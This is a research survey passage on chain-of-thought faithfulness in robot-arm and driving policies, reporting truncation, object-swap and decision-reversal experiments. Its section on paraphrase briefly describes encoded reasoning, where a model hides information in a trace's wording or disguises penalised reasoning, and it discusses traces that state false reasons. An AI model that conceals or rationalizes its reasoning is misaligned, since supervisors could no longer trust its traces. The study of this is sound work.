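Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, compared several ways to train a policy on reasoning traces so that it can act without writing them. With reasoning dropout, the policy learns to act both with and without a trace, so a user can switch the trace off. With reasoning pre-training, the policy first learns to write traces and then learns to act without them. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, they found that the full reasoning policy and the dropout policy each succeeded in around 90% of episodes, even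 though the dropout policy wrote no traces during the test. *Explicit ECoT*, the model card of a separately released policy for the same benchmark, gives their exact figures as 90.8% for the full reasoning policy and 82.0% for a standard policy that had never learned from reasoning. Reasoning pre-training raised success by 5.4 percentage points over the standard policy.

Chen and colleagues also tried "thinking tokens", a robot counterpart to the rows of dots in Lanham and colleagues' experiment. No version improved on the standard policy. As with language models, extra computation before the output did not produce the gain alone.

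The trace mattered more in real-world tasks based on Bridge, a dataset of robot manipulation. Both methods beat the standard policy and ran about three times as fast as full reasoning, but full reasoning performed best. Dropout did worse than pre-training, the reverse of the LIBERO result. Chen and colleagues suggest on their project page that dropout suits narrower domains, and that turning the reasoning back on seems to fix many of the dropout policy's failures.

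In *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) train a policy whose mode the user chooses with a marker in the input. The policy can act directly, think before acting, or follow a plan that someone else supplies. Half of the training samples use the thinking mode, and a quarter use each of the other two. On three of the hardest tasks from ClevrSkills, a simulated benchmark with mostly simple objects, the policy performed similarly whether it acted directly or wrote its own reasoning first. The comparison is particularly clean because both modes used the same weights.

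Hybrid training also beat ordinary training when the policy acted directly. The average success rate on LIBERO was 93.7%, against 92.1% for the same model design trained without reasoning data, and most of the gain came from the Goal and Long suites. On a real arm, success was 63% against 41%, though each figure has a standard error of 7 percentage points. The advantage on LIBERO disappeared when both policies started from OpenVLA. Mazzaglia and colleagues think that learning from reasoning may make up for missing robot training, but they note that both policies, at about 95%, were close to the benchmark's ceiling.

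*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* reports large gains in simulation for ERVLA, a policy trained with reasoning traces in about half of its examples that generated none when it ran. ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of episodes on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without any reasoning. On VLABench, a harder benchmark that tests commonsense and indirect instructions, the rates were 53.2% and 40.9%.

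| Study and benchmark | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning, run without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, LIBERO-90 (dropout) | 82.0% | about 90% |
| Mazzaglia and colleagues, LIBERO | 92.1% | 93.7% |
| Mazzaglia and colleagues, real arm | 41% | 63% |
| ERVLA, LIBERO-Plus | 70.8% | 86.9% |
| ERVLA, VLABench | 40.9% | 53.2% |

Each row of the table compares two separately trained networks, neither of which generated any text while acting. The table therefore measures the benefit of learning from reasoning, not the effect of switching off a given policy's trace. Evidence on that effect comes from the ClevrSkills comparison and, less directly, from the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

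### Using a trace without needing it

Results like these don't show that the traces were unfaithful. Even if an arm can do a task without the text, the text may still have been the reason for what it did when the text was present.

Learning to write reasoning during training can still influence a policy that runs without a trace. Chen and colleagues conclude that this learning gives the network better internal representations, and that attending to the written text helps it use them to choose actions. For example, a network that had to write down object positions during training might become better at locating the object named in the instruction, and it would keep this skill when it writes nothing. Much of the benefit of reasoning would then come from training, so a small difference between running with and without a trace wouldn't show that the policy ignores the text when it does write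 some.

A policy can also use a trace that it doesn't need. In the earlier notation, deleting the trace lets us compare p(a | z, o), the probability of an action after the policy's own trace z, with p(a | ∅, o), the probability after an empty one. Whether the text steers the action depends on how p(a | z, o) varies across many traces. Imagine a policy that goes to whatever object its trace names and, if there is no trace, works out the object from the image and the instruction. Deleting its traces changes nothing as long as they name the right object, but replacing "bowl" with "plate" in the trace would send the arm to the plate.

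Mazzaglia and colleagues' experiments suggest that their policy is partly like this. Its own reasoning made little difference on the three ClevrSkills tasks, but success rose when they replaced that reasoning during movements with text from the program that solves the benchmark's tasks. A policy whose actions did not depend on its trace could not have improved, so this one must have used information in the replacement text that its own text lacked.

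Success rates can also hide an effect on individual actions. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment with deleted and replaced traces, many gripper commands changed with no detectable change in the success rate.

Developers sometimes remove a trace because the policy depends on it. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* describes a version of its model that writes out its reasoning and then generates the action as more tokens. Adding reasoning data from more sources eventually made this version worse, by 3.6 percentage points on VLABench's standard tasks. The proposed explanation is that mistakes in the trace carried over into the action. If that is right, the paper's ERVLA model runs without a trace because the text had too much influence on the motion, and its good results without one don't show that the earlier traces were rationalizations.

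Reasoning dropout makes the result of a deletion even harder to interpret. A policy trained without dropout may fail when its trace is missing because it has never seen that situation, while one trained with dropout will probably still work because it has been trained to act without a trace. The two could give opposite results even if they rely on their text equally when it is present. Dropout may also reduce that reliance, since it trains the network to predict the action from the image alone. If a policy still works after a deletion, the test can't show whether it relies less on its text or has only learned to handle missing traces.

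Still, success without a trace has some bearing on faithfulness, because it shows that the network can choose a suitable action without using the text and may do the same when the text is present. A trace that the policy needs must carry some of the information the action depends on, but one it doesn't need could be incomplete or wrong without visibly affecting the task. Anyone who plans to supervise a robot by reading its reasoning therefore has good reason to worry about such a policy, although deleting the trace doesn't by itself prove that the policy's traces are false.

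### What truncation can show for a robot

If partial traces resemble a policy's training data, and cutting a trace changes the policy's actions more than re-inserting the full trace does, the text has some influence on the motion. Researchers can also repeat the cut after each field to find the point after which more text no longer changes the actions. An engineer who wants a faster policy could try removing the fields after that point.

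Truncation is less informative about why the robot acted. A typical language-model trace gives the considerations before the answer, but an ECoT trace puts the movement command before the positions of the gripper and the objects. If the action stops changing once the policy has written "move left", the object positions may have played no part in the decision, or the network may have located the objects internally and used their positions to choose the command before writing them down. In the second case, cutting the later fields would have no effect on the action, even though they accurately describe positions that influenced it.

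Alpamayo's one-sentence traces leave less to cut. For example, a trace might give a crossing pedestrian as the reason for slowing down. If the trajectory stays the same when a researcher removes the words about the pedestrian, the model may be acting on its stated decision but not using its stated reason. Supervisors often want to check the reason because it indicates whether the car has detected the pedestrian. Removing the words can't establish whether the pedestrian affected the decision through the camera image. Results from deleting whole driving traces or replacing them with filler are easier to judge alongside other edits to the same models. Truncation doesn't apply to policies that act first and explain afterwards.

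The choice of task probably matters in robotics, as it did in text. Mazzaglia and colleagues expect reasoning at run time to matter more on tasks that require memory or complex inference, which are still rare in robotics research. A robot arm that stacks blocks equally well with or without a reasoning trace may need one to remember which drawer it has already searched.

Even a large, reliable effect from truncation doesn't show what the text contributed, because cutting fields removes all their statements at once and also changes the input's length and format. An arm may move differently without the words "pick up the bowl" even if those words weren't what sent it to the bowl. To test whether they were, researchers have to keep the trace complete and change the object it names.

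## Inserted errors: changing the object named in a robot arm's reasoning

The inserted-error test keeps the reasoning trace complete but makes one of its statements false.

### Mistakes in a language model's reasoning

In the text version, Lanham and colleagues had a language model rewrite one sentence of a trace to contain a mistake. The assistant model then wrote the rest of the trace and gave an answer. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, even though 7.2% was slightly closer.

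They scored this test the same way as truncation, by how often the answer changed. The area over the curve ranged from 0.52 on the algebra problems to 0.07 on the easy science questions, and the eight tasks ranked in almost the same order as under truncation. Every task scored higher this time, but this doesn't show that a false sentence has a stronger effect than a missing one. The model wrote a new ending for each trace, with some randomness, so its answer could have changed even without the mistake. Having it write a new ending after the original sentence would show how often that happens.

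### Swapping the object in DeepThinkVLA's trace

Trinh and colleagues ran a version of this test on DeepThinkVLA, the arm policy that writes a new trace before every ten motor commands. A program replaces each object name in a text with another name, drawn at random from a list of 29 that covers all four LIBERO suites. Every mention of an object gets the same replacement, and the other words stay the same. The instruction "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box".

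The program can edit the trace in the same way. In one stove episode, it replaced the stove's name with "cream cheese", so the trace described cream cheese with a knob on the right of the scene and ended with an instruction to turn that knob. The position and movement were still correct for the stove. DeepThinkVLA generates its motor commands directly after the edited text, so it can't correct the mistake later in the trace, as a language model can.

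The main experiment used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal and four combinations of instruction and trace. Each combination had 600 episodes, with 20 per task for each of three random seeds.

| Instruction | Trace | Success, all tasks | Turn on the stove | Put the wine bottle on the rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | The policy's own | 97.3% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Intact | The policy's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% | 60.0% | 53.3% |
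| Swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Swapped | A correct trace, supplied by the researchers | 59.3% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

To obtain the correct traces, the researchers ran the policy separately at each step with the true instruction and the current camera image. They discarded the motor commands from this run and gave its trace to the policy that had the false instruction. The true goal could therefore influence the arm's actions only through the trace.

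Supplying the correct trace raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, a gain of 47.8 percentage points (95% interval 31.7 to 63.8). Trinh and colleagues had chosen this comparison as their main test before they ran the episodes with supplied traces. Success rose on all ten tasks, with gains ranging from 10.0 points (the wine bottle on the rack) to 86.7 points (the stove). The correct trace could not have helped if the trace had only repeated what the camera image already determined. Repeated runs gave identical outcomes, so random variation between runs can't explain the result. The interval reflects variation between tasks, and it may be too narrow because there were only ten.

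The correct trace recovered only part of the loss, leaving success 38.0 points below the unedited policy's 97.3%. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points because they expected the trace, not the instruction, to determine which object the arm acts on. The result contradicts that hypothesis. The instruction is in the same context as the trace when the policy generates its commands, so it can influence them directly. Some of the gap may also come from the conflict between the two texts, which would have been rare in training.

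Swapping only the instruction lowered the success rate by 38.0 points, and swapping only the trace lowered it by 20.8. The two edits differed in how the false names were chosen as well as where they appeared, so the larger drop doesn't establish that the instruction matters more. The program drew new names for the trace in every episode, whereas each task had only three false instructions, one per seed. The particular names may matter a good deal, since one task, putting the bowl on the plate, still succeeded in 48.3% of episodes after a false instruction, while four others never did. Trinh and colleagues had calculated in advance that ten tasks were too few to test the difference between the two drops reliably, and they report it without a significance test.

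### Why the effect is largest on LIBERO-Goal

Earlier runs, on a slightly different software setup, covered all four suites. In these runs, the instruction was intact and only the trace was false.

| Suite | Scenes for the ten tasks | What language must supply | Success lost when the trace was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 1 | The goal itself | 19.3 points |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 1 | Which of two identical bowls to pick up | 6.2 points |
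| LIBERO-Long | 9 | Little, because the scene largely fixes the task | 4.7 points |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which item to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

The LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so the policy has to get the goal from the instruction or the trace. A false trace makes one of these two sources wrong.

This explanation may also cover LIBERO-Object, even though language appears to be needed there too, to identify the item. Each task has its own scene, so a policy could learn in training which item belongs to which scene and then hardly need the text. The same may be true of LIBERO-Long, where eight of the nine scenes have a single task. The LIBERO-Spatial tasks share a scene but start from different arrangements of the objects, which could also reveal the right bowl.

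This resembles the pattern in language models, where traces had the least effect on questions the model could answer without them. The evidence for robots is weaker because it consists of four numbers that Trinh and colleagues already had when they planned their main experiment. They also planned to check, across all 40 tasks, whether the effect shrank as the image became more informative. They dropped this analysis because their measure, the number of objects of the same kind as the target, was the same for every task in three of the four suites.

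### The five filmed episodes

A failed episode doesn't show that the arm went to the falsely named object, because the simulator checks only whether the arm achieved the original goal. An arm that stalled until time ran out would also fail. To see what the arm did, Trinh and colleagues rendered video of five episodes of the stove task with the instruction intact and the trace swapped.

The false names were basket, moka pot, milk, cream cheese and cream cheese box. Of these objects, only the cream cheese was in the scene. The arm turned on the stove in the three episodes that named an absent object. In the two that named the cream cheese, it acted on the cream cheese and failed. The text still gave the stove's position in at least one of these failures, so the false name seems to have mattered more there than the correct location.

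Five episodes are too few to establish a rule. If two of the five had failed for unrelated reasons, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that they were the two with the cream cheese. A rough calculation from the published list of names gives the rule some further support. About ten of the 28 possible replacements for "stove" refer to something in the scene. If the arm failed exactly when the program drew one of these, it would fail in about 36% of episodes, and the actual rate on this task was 40%.

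But the pattern can't hold for every task. With swapped traces, the arm put the bowl on top of the cabinet in 98.3% of episodes, slightly more often than with intact traces. If the swapped traces mentioned both the bowl and the cabinet, at least one false name should have matched something else in the scene in roughly half of the episodes, yet the arm almost always succeeded. Scoring every episode for whether the arm pursued the falsely named object would show how general the pattern is.

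### Other explanations for the rescue

DeepThinkVLA usually writes its trace and commands in one call. To use an edited or supplied trace, the software starts a second call with that text as input, and the markers that open and close the trace then appear twice. The swapped and correct traces went through this procedure, but the traces in the other two conditions did not. The 47.8-point recovery, the 38.0-point gap and the 20.8-point drop from a swapped trace therefore all come from comparisons in which both the procedure and the text differ.

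The duplicated markers don't identify any goal, so they can't explain why the arm achieved the right goal more often. They could still affect the size of the result. If a swapped trace is no better for the policy than its own trace supplied in the same way, the procedure causes a loss of at most 20.8 points when the instruction is intact. If the loss is no larger with a false instruction, at least 17.2 points of the 38.0-point gap must have another cause. Supplying the policy's own trace over whole episodes would measure the loss directly, without these assumptions.

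The experiment also lacks a condition with a false instruction and an empty trace. When the policy writes its own trace from a false instruction, the trace is misleading. Supplying the correct trace removes the misleading one and adds the right information, so some of the rescue may come from the removal alone. The program changes the nouns in an instruction but not the verbs, and "turn on" fits only one of the ten tasks, so a policy without a trace might sometimes have found the stove from the verb.

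Some evidence suggests that changing object names matters more than disturbing the reasoning in general. In the earlier runs, Trinh and colleagues also tried six other edits, including shuffled sentences, reversed directions and random tokens, but the object swap did the most damage. Karnik and colleagues summarize these findings as sensitivity to object references but not to sentence order, spatial terms or coherent wording.

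Karnik and colleagues found a weaker effect in their own experiments on the same policy. When they made the statements about an object's identity false and left the instruction intact, success was 87%, compared with 86% for the original traces. The interval for the difference runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 7. The average loss over the four suites in the earlier runs was about 8 points, so the two results are somewhat inconsistent if the 100 episodes were spread evenly over the suites. Many gripper commands changed, but how closely the gripper approached the correct object did not detectably change.

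Part of the disagreement may come from how the experiments were designed. Karnik and colleagues changed one type of statement at a time and used LIBERO-Plus, where the policy fails more often for other reasons. Their instructions also always named the right object, so the policy could still get the goal from the instruction when the trace was wrong. The large rescue occurred when the trace was the only correct source. DeepThinkVLA may depend on its trace mainly when it can't get the goal from anywhere else.

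### False plans in other policies

How much a reasoning trace affects what a model does varies between models. In a test that Trinh and colleagues cite, other researchers paired the traces of GraspVLA, another arm policy, with instructions for different tasks. The arm completed the task in the trace in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. Some driving models hardly respond to edited reasoning, while false reasoning sharply lowered a navigation model's scores.

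Unlike the DeepThinkVLA study, *CoTinyVLA* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with an empty text, although the instruction was correct throughout. CoTinyVLA is a small arm policy (0.9 billion parameters) that writes a plan once per episode. Before each chunk of eight motor commands, it adds a short note with the current step of the plan, the gripper's state and the next movement. The researchers replaced the plan with an empty one or with a plan for a different task, in 20 episodes each of LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. Without these edits, the policy succeeded in all 40 episodes.

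With an empty plan, success fell to 40% on LIBERO-Goal and 80% on LIBERO-Spatial. With a plan for a different task, it fell to 35% and 75%. The effect was again larger on LIBERO-Goal. Lee and colleagues think this is because a plan has to supply the order of subgoals in that suite. But the benchmark's files define only one goal condition for each LIBERO-Goal task, so the shared scene seems at least as good an explanation.

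The false plan did only five points worse than the empty one, a difference of one episode in each suite, and both changed the motor commands by similar amounts. So CoTinyVLA needs a proper plan but shows little sign of following a false one. Much of the loss may come from lacking correct information, or from an empty plan being unfamiliar input. Some may also have come through the notes written after the plan. On LIBERO-Spatial, their step number went backwards in 13.0% of chunks when the plan was empty, compared with 0.8% normally.

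In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 91% of episodes without a trace and 86% with one, a difference that chance could explain. So if a false trace lowers its success, the trace is more likely to be misleading the policy than depriving it of something it needs, at least when the instruction is correct.

### Correcting a trace on a real arm

All these experiments took place in simulation. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports a test on a physical arm in which a person corrected the policy's own errors instead of inserting new ones. The tasks were those that were hardest for the policy, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an object absent from its training data. The person could interrupt each episode once and comment in ordinary language, for example that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT then rewrote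 the policy's trace to fit the comment, and the policy acted on the corrected trace for five steps before continuing as usual.

Success rose from 32% to 80% when a person's comments were used to correct the trace. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the person supplied information that the policy lacked. The question for faithfulness is whether the improvement came through the trace. Zawalski and colleagues gave similar help to two policies that don't write traces, OpenVLA and RT-2-X, by having ChatGPT add the comment to the instruction. Neither improved as much. This suggests that the trace was a useful place for the correction, though the policies also differ in how they were built and trained. A closer comparison would add the comment to the reasoning policy's own instruction without editing its trace.

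This experiment complements the object swap on DeepThinkVLA. The instruction was correct and the policy's own errors were realistic, but the person chose when to intervene and what to say. The object swap follows a fixed rule and has a matched comparison for every episode, but it creates errors that a policy would seldom make, such as describing a block of cream cheese as having a knob.

### What dependence on content says about faithfulness

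In the notation used earlier, the rescue rules out the case where p(a | z, o) is the same for every trace z. The instruction, which is part of o, stayed the same while the trace changed, so the trace affected what the arm did.

However, the experiment created a conflict between the trace and the instruction. In ordinary episodes the two agree and either might be enough to guide the arm, so the rescue doesn't show that the policy relies on its trace in those episodes.

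The policy may also use some parts of a trace and not others. The object swap tests only object names, but DeepThinkVLA's traces also describe the gripper. In Karnik and colleagues' unedited runs, when a trace described an upcoming release, the gripper opened in 8.7% of the following action chunks and closed in 23.7%. A supervisor could have good reason to trust the trace about which object the arm will approach, but not about when it will let go.

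The test also doesn't examine how the policy produced the trace. A policy could always pick the nearest object, write that it chose the object because the instruction called for it, and then move to whatever object the trace names. Swapping the name would redirect the arm every time, so the action would depend completely on the text, but the stated reason would still be false. An inserted error tests the second factor of the policy, p(a | z, o), while this kind of false reason arises in the first, p(z | o).

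A policy can also score badly on this test because it correctly ignores an error. If the trace mentions milk and there is none on the table, the policy should disregard that statement and turn on the stove, as the arm did in one of the filmed episodes. On this test, that would count as weak dependence on the text. Training a policy to follow every statement in its trace would improve its score but also make it act on its own mistakes.

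These experiments show that editing a robot's trace can correct its behavior, which requires only that its actions depend on the trace's content. Someone who reads the trace to learn why the robot acted also needs to know that the policy wrote down its actual reasons.

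## Reversed and paraphrased reasoning in driving models

A driving trace consists mainly of a decision, such as slowing down or steering left, so researchers usually falsify it by reversing the decision instead of renaming an object. They also need to know how far the trajectory moves when only the wording changes, so they use the paraphrase test, which had a different purpose in language models.

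### Hidden information in a language model's wording

Lanham and colleagues used paraphrase to look for encoded reasoning, which is information in a trace's punctuation or phrasing that a human reader wouldn't notice. Cutting such a trace short could change the answer, but the visible content wouldn't explain why. They suggest that training on human feedback could cause encoded reasoning. A model might learn to pack more information into fewer words if the training rewards correct answers but also favours short ones, or to disguise certain kinds of reasoning if the training penalizes them.

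Lanham and colleagues had a language model reword the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. This model didn't see the question, which made it less likely to steer the text towards the right answer. The assistant model then wrote the rest of the trace and answered. They avoided rewording whole traces because the assistant could have copied the answer stated at the end.

On almost all tasks, accuracy was about the same after a reworded trace as after the original, so the benefit of reasoning probably did not come from the phrasing. The result is most informative on the algebra problems, where reasoning had raised accuracy by 15 points. Only one other task had gained more than four points, so the rest had little gain for a paraphrase to remove. The assistant also wrote the end of each trace itself, so it could have encoded information there again.

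Driving researchers use paraphrase as a control for sensitivity to wording. Manalu and colleagues, for example, subtract the model's response to a paraphrase from the effects they tabulate, so those effects don't answer Lanham and colleagues' question for driving models. A large response to the paraphrase wouldn't be evidence of a hidden message either, because a network can react to any change in its input. To answer the question, researchers would have to test whether rewording the traces makes the driving worse.

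Sampling several reasoning traces for the same scene provides a rough paraphrase test. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) notes that such traces differ mostly because of chance in sampling, and reports that more varied reasoning may not lead to more varied driving. This could happen if the reasoning doesn't affect the driving, but also if it does and the traces are different wordings of the same decision.

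### Five edits to a driving trace

Manalu and colleagues fed edited traces to four driving models and kept the images, motion history and random seed fixed. The examples below are condensed from theirs.

| Edit | Method | Original trace | Edited trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | Dots and line breaks, matched in length | Keep the lane, since nobody nearby needs attention | Dots only |
| Mistake | A language model rewrites the decision | Nudge left, because a stopped truck blocks the right | Nudge right, because a stopped truck blocks the left |
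| Negation | A fixed template denies the decision | Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk | The path is clear, so continue at the same speed |
| Borrowed sentence | A decision from another scene replaces the original | Slow down for speed bumps | Accelerate to keep the distance to the car ahead |
| Deletion | All text removed | Resume speed, because the toll signal is green | Nothing |

A separate language model labelled the decision in each trace by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and direction (left, straight, right). The researchers used these labels to choose a new decision that differed from the original in speed, direction or both. The mistake, negation and borrowed sentence introduce such a decision. Filler and deletion test whether the model needs any meaningful text.

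They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of annotated driving scenes, and the two Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. They also ran AutoVLA on the NVIDIA events to see whether its results depended on the benchmark. The table gives the mean effect of each edit in metres of ADE, after subtracting the effect of the paraphrase. The last column gives the effect of blanking the cameras.

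| Model and benchmark | Deletion | Filler | Borrowed sentence | Mistake | Negation | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
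| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to missing text than to a changed decision. Averaged over both models, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with filler changed the path 15.65% as much as blanking the cameras did, compared with 3.26% for the three edits that changed the decision. For ORION, the edit that introduced a mistake had no more effect than a paraphrase. Deletion and filler had the two largest effects on AutoVLA on both benchmarks, so its results don't depend on one set of scenes.

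Manalu and colleagues conclude that the presence or form of the text matters more to these two models than its driving content. That may be partly because the edits covered different amounts of text. The decision edits replaced an entire Alpamayo trace, which is one sentence, but only the block that explains the action in AutoVLA and only the justification that follows a recommended action in ORION. If the recommendation stayed in place, ORION's text still contained the original decision, and a small response could mean that the model used the unedited recommendation.

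The averages also obscure some sensitivity to content. The mistake moved AutoVLA's path by 0.196 m on one benchmark and 0.261 m on the other, and negation moved ORION's path more than half as far as deletion did. Oddly, AutoVLA responded to the mistake but hardly to negation, while ORION did the opposite. A model that acted on the decision should respond to both edits, unless they tended to change different aspects of it.

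Alpamayo-1.5 responded most clearly to the content of its reasoning. All three changed decisions moved its path, by 0.475 to 0.639 m on average, and the mistake moved the final point of the path by 2.09 m. Deleting the sentence had almost the same effect as paraphrasing it, so a truncation test alone would have suggested that the model's reasoning doesn't affect its path. The model appears not to need the sentence to plan much the same path, but it plans a different path after a contradictory one.

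### Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5

Manalu and colleagues compare the two Alpamayo models to see the effect of reinforcement learning, which they say only Alpamayo-1.5 received. A mistake had about a third more effect on Alpamayo-1.5 than on the other model, but negation had six times as much effect and a borrowed sentence almost seven times as much.

Unfamiliar wording doesn't easily explain Alpamayo-R1's uneven response, since the borrowed sentences were real driving decisions and had the smallest effect of the three. The model may mainly use text about things visible in the scene. In the example of a mistake, the edited trace still mentions the stopped truck, whereas a borrowed sentence may mention a car or a speed bump that isn't there. Sorting the borrowed sentences by whether their objects appear in the new scene would test this.

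Reinforcement learning could have strengthened the link between text and motion. According to *CausalDriveBench*, the reward for Alpamayo-1.5 combined reasoning quality, trajectory quality and the consistency between the two. But a model can be consistent either by making its motion follow its text or by writing text that fits the motion it would have produced anyway, and only the first makes the text a cause of the motion. The larger response to edits suggests that training led to some of the first, although comparing two released models can't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of other differences between them.

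Another test by Manalu and colleagues complicates this reading. They took unedited traces that described a move to the left or right and checked which side the planned path ended on.

| Model and benchmark | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
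| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The model whose path responded most to changed decisions therefore ended on the side it had stated no more often than chance. AutoVLA's path almost always matched its text, but changing the text had little effect on the path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a trace about turning left and a left turn without either influencing the other.

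The Alpamayo figures may overstate the mismatch, because its traces often describe a nudge, a small shift within or just beyond the lane. If the road bends to the right, a car that nudges left around a parked truck still ends up to the right of where it started. Measuring the shift from the centre of the lane would be a fairer test. The type of manoeuvre could explain why AutoVLA does so well, since a gap of 7 m suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions.

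### Contradictory rationales in one scene

*CausalDriveBench* reports a more drastic edit. In its test scene, the car is accelerating straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five rationales in turn:

- a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk, so be cautious
- the light has turned red, so brake immediately
- accelerate through the junction
- turn left
- turn right

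A model that acts on its reasoning should produce five different paths. The researchers tested two driving models, Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD. They also masked the camera images, the car's motion history or both, to see whether the text mattered more when the model had less other input.

For both models, the five paths nearly coincided when images and motion history were available. Masking the history alone made no difference. When the researchers masked the images, OpenREAD's paths began to spread apart, and they spread further when the history was masked too, roughly in line with the rationales. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed together even with both inputs masked. Removing the rationale while keeping images and history did not change Alpamayo-1.5's path and changed OpenREAD's only slightly.

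In the same test, the paths of two general-purpose vision-language models didn't follow the rationales either. When the images were masked, the paths became degenerate or close to zero. The masked-image results provide little evidence about how these models use reasoning, because the models no longer produced sensible motion.

From these results, *CausalDriveBench* concludes that current driving models produce reasoning "in parallel with, rather than upstream of, trajectory generation". In the notation used earlier, p(a | z, o) would equal p(a | o).

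OpenREAD is a counterexample in the same experiment. Under some masking, different rationales led to different paths, which could not have happened if its reasoning ran entirely in parallel with its motion planning. Its text can affect the motion, but the images usually have more influence.

For Alpamayo-1.5, the conclusion conflicts with Manalu and colleagues' results over 349 events and with the braking experiment in *VLADriveBench*. The results may conflict less than they seem to. *CausalDriveBench* describes the paths in words such as "no effect" and gives no distances for this test, and the shift of about 0.4 m in *VLADriveBench* would be hard to see in a plot of a path tens of metres long. The green-light scene may also be one where the text matters little.

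Another possibility is that the inserted text never properly reached Alpamayo-1.5's action expert. With no images and no motion history, the model produced the same path for "turn left" and "turn right", which is surprising because the text was then almost the only information it had about what to do. The scene also came from nuScenes, a dataset that doesn't use the input format Alpamayo was designed for. The researchers could test this explanation with a positive control, using the same method to insert a braking sentence in a scene where another study had found an effect.

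### Causal questions and trajectory accuracy

The second piece of evidence for parallel reasoning in *CausalDriveBench* is the lack of correlation between 13 models' accuracy on the benchmark's questions and the error of their trajectories against recorded driving. The 7,285 questions cover what does and doesn't affect the car. Their labels separate objects that influence the car now, such as a green light, from objects that could soon do so, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, and from irrelevant ones, such as a parked car well to the side.

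The correlation between trajectory error and question score was about −0.1. A strong link between the two skills would make it clearly negative, because a low error is good. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate trajectories, with an error of 0.68 m, but came seventh on the questions. Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, came first on the questions with 70.6% and fifth on trajectories. On average, a model's two ranks were 4.5 places apart, about the same as in two random orderings of 13 models.

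This shows that a good score on causal questions does not guarantee good driving, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness. With 13 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also differ in how they output motion, which could hide a link between reasoning and driving. *CausalDriveBench* attributes much of the twelvefold spread in trajectory error to whether a model has a dedicated component for waypoints or writes coordinates as text.

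More importantly, a correlation across models doesn't measure whether a given model uses its own trace. If 13 models all followed their reasoning perfectly but varied in how precisely they could draw a path, their scores on the two tests could be unrelated even though every trajectory depended on the text. The questions were also separate from the reasoning that preceded a trajectory, so a model could answer them badly and still write an accurate trace when driving.

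Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing whether the reasoning trace affects the path. The researchers described a change to the scene in the prompt, for example that the light had been red, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases, and Alpamayo-1.5's did in 34.0%. Words can therefore change Alpamayo-1.5's output, though its path changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8% of cases. This still doesn't test the trace, because the words were in the prompt. Most of the prompts also asked for a path over the past two seconds, which is an unusual task for a driving model.

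The evidence fits a weaker claim than the one in *CausalDriveBench*. In the driving models that respond to their reasoning, the text usually has less effect than the images and the car's own motion.

### Why an arm followed edited text and most cars did not

When Trinh and colleagues gave DeepThinkVLA a correct reasoning trace, its success rate recovered by almost 48 points, whereas editing the driving models' reasoning mostly moved the predicted path by less than a metre. Part of this difference comes from how the effects were measured. They could accumulate over the robot arm's episodes, but Manalu and colleagues measured only single predictions.

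The contrast isn't consistent either. Karnik and colleagues applied one method to both kinds of robot and found that corrected reasoning changed Alpamayo 1.5's driving in the intended direction but had little effect on DeepThinkVLA. So the type of robot is unlikely to explain the contrast by itself. Four differences between the experiments could matter.

The effect of editing a trace may depend on whether language has to supply the goal. In the arm experiment, only the supplied trace named the right goal, whereas a driving model can usually infer what to do next from the road, the traffic and its driving instruction. This explanation also fits Karnik and colleagues' weaker result for DeepThinkVLA, where the instructions already gave the correct goal. It doesn't explain why Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 responded so differently to the same kinds of edit on the same events.

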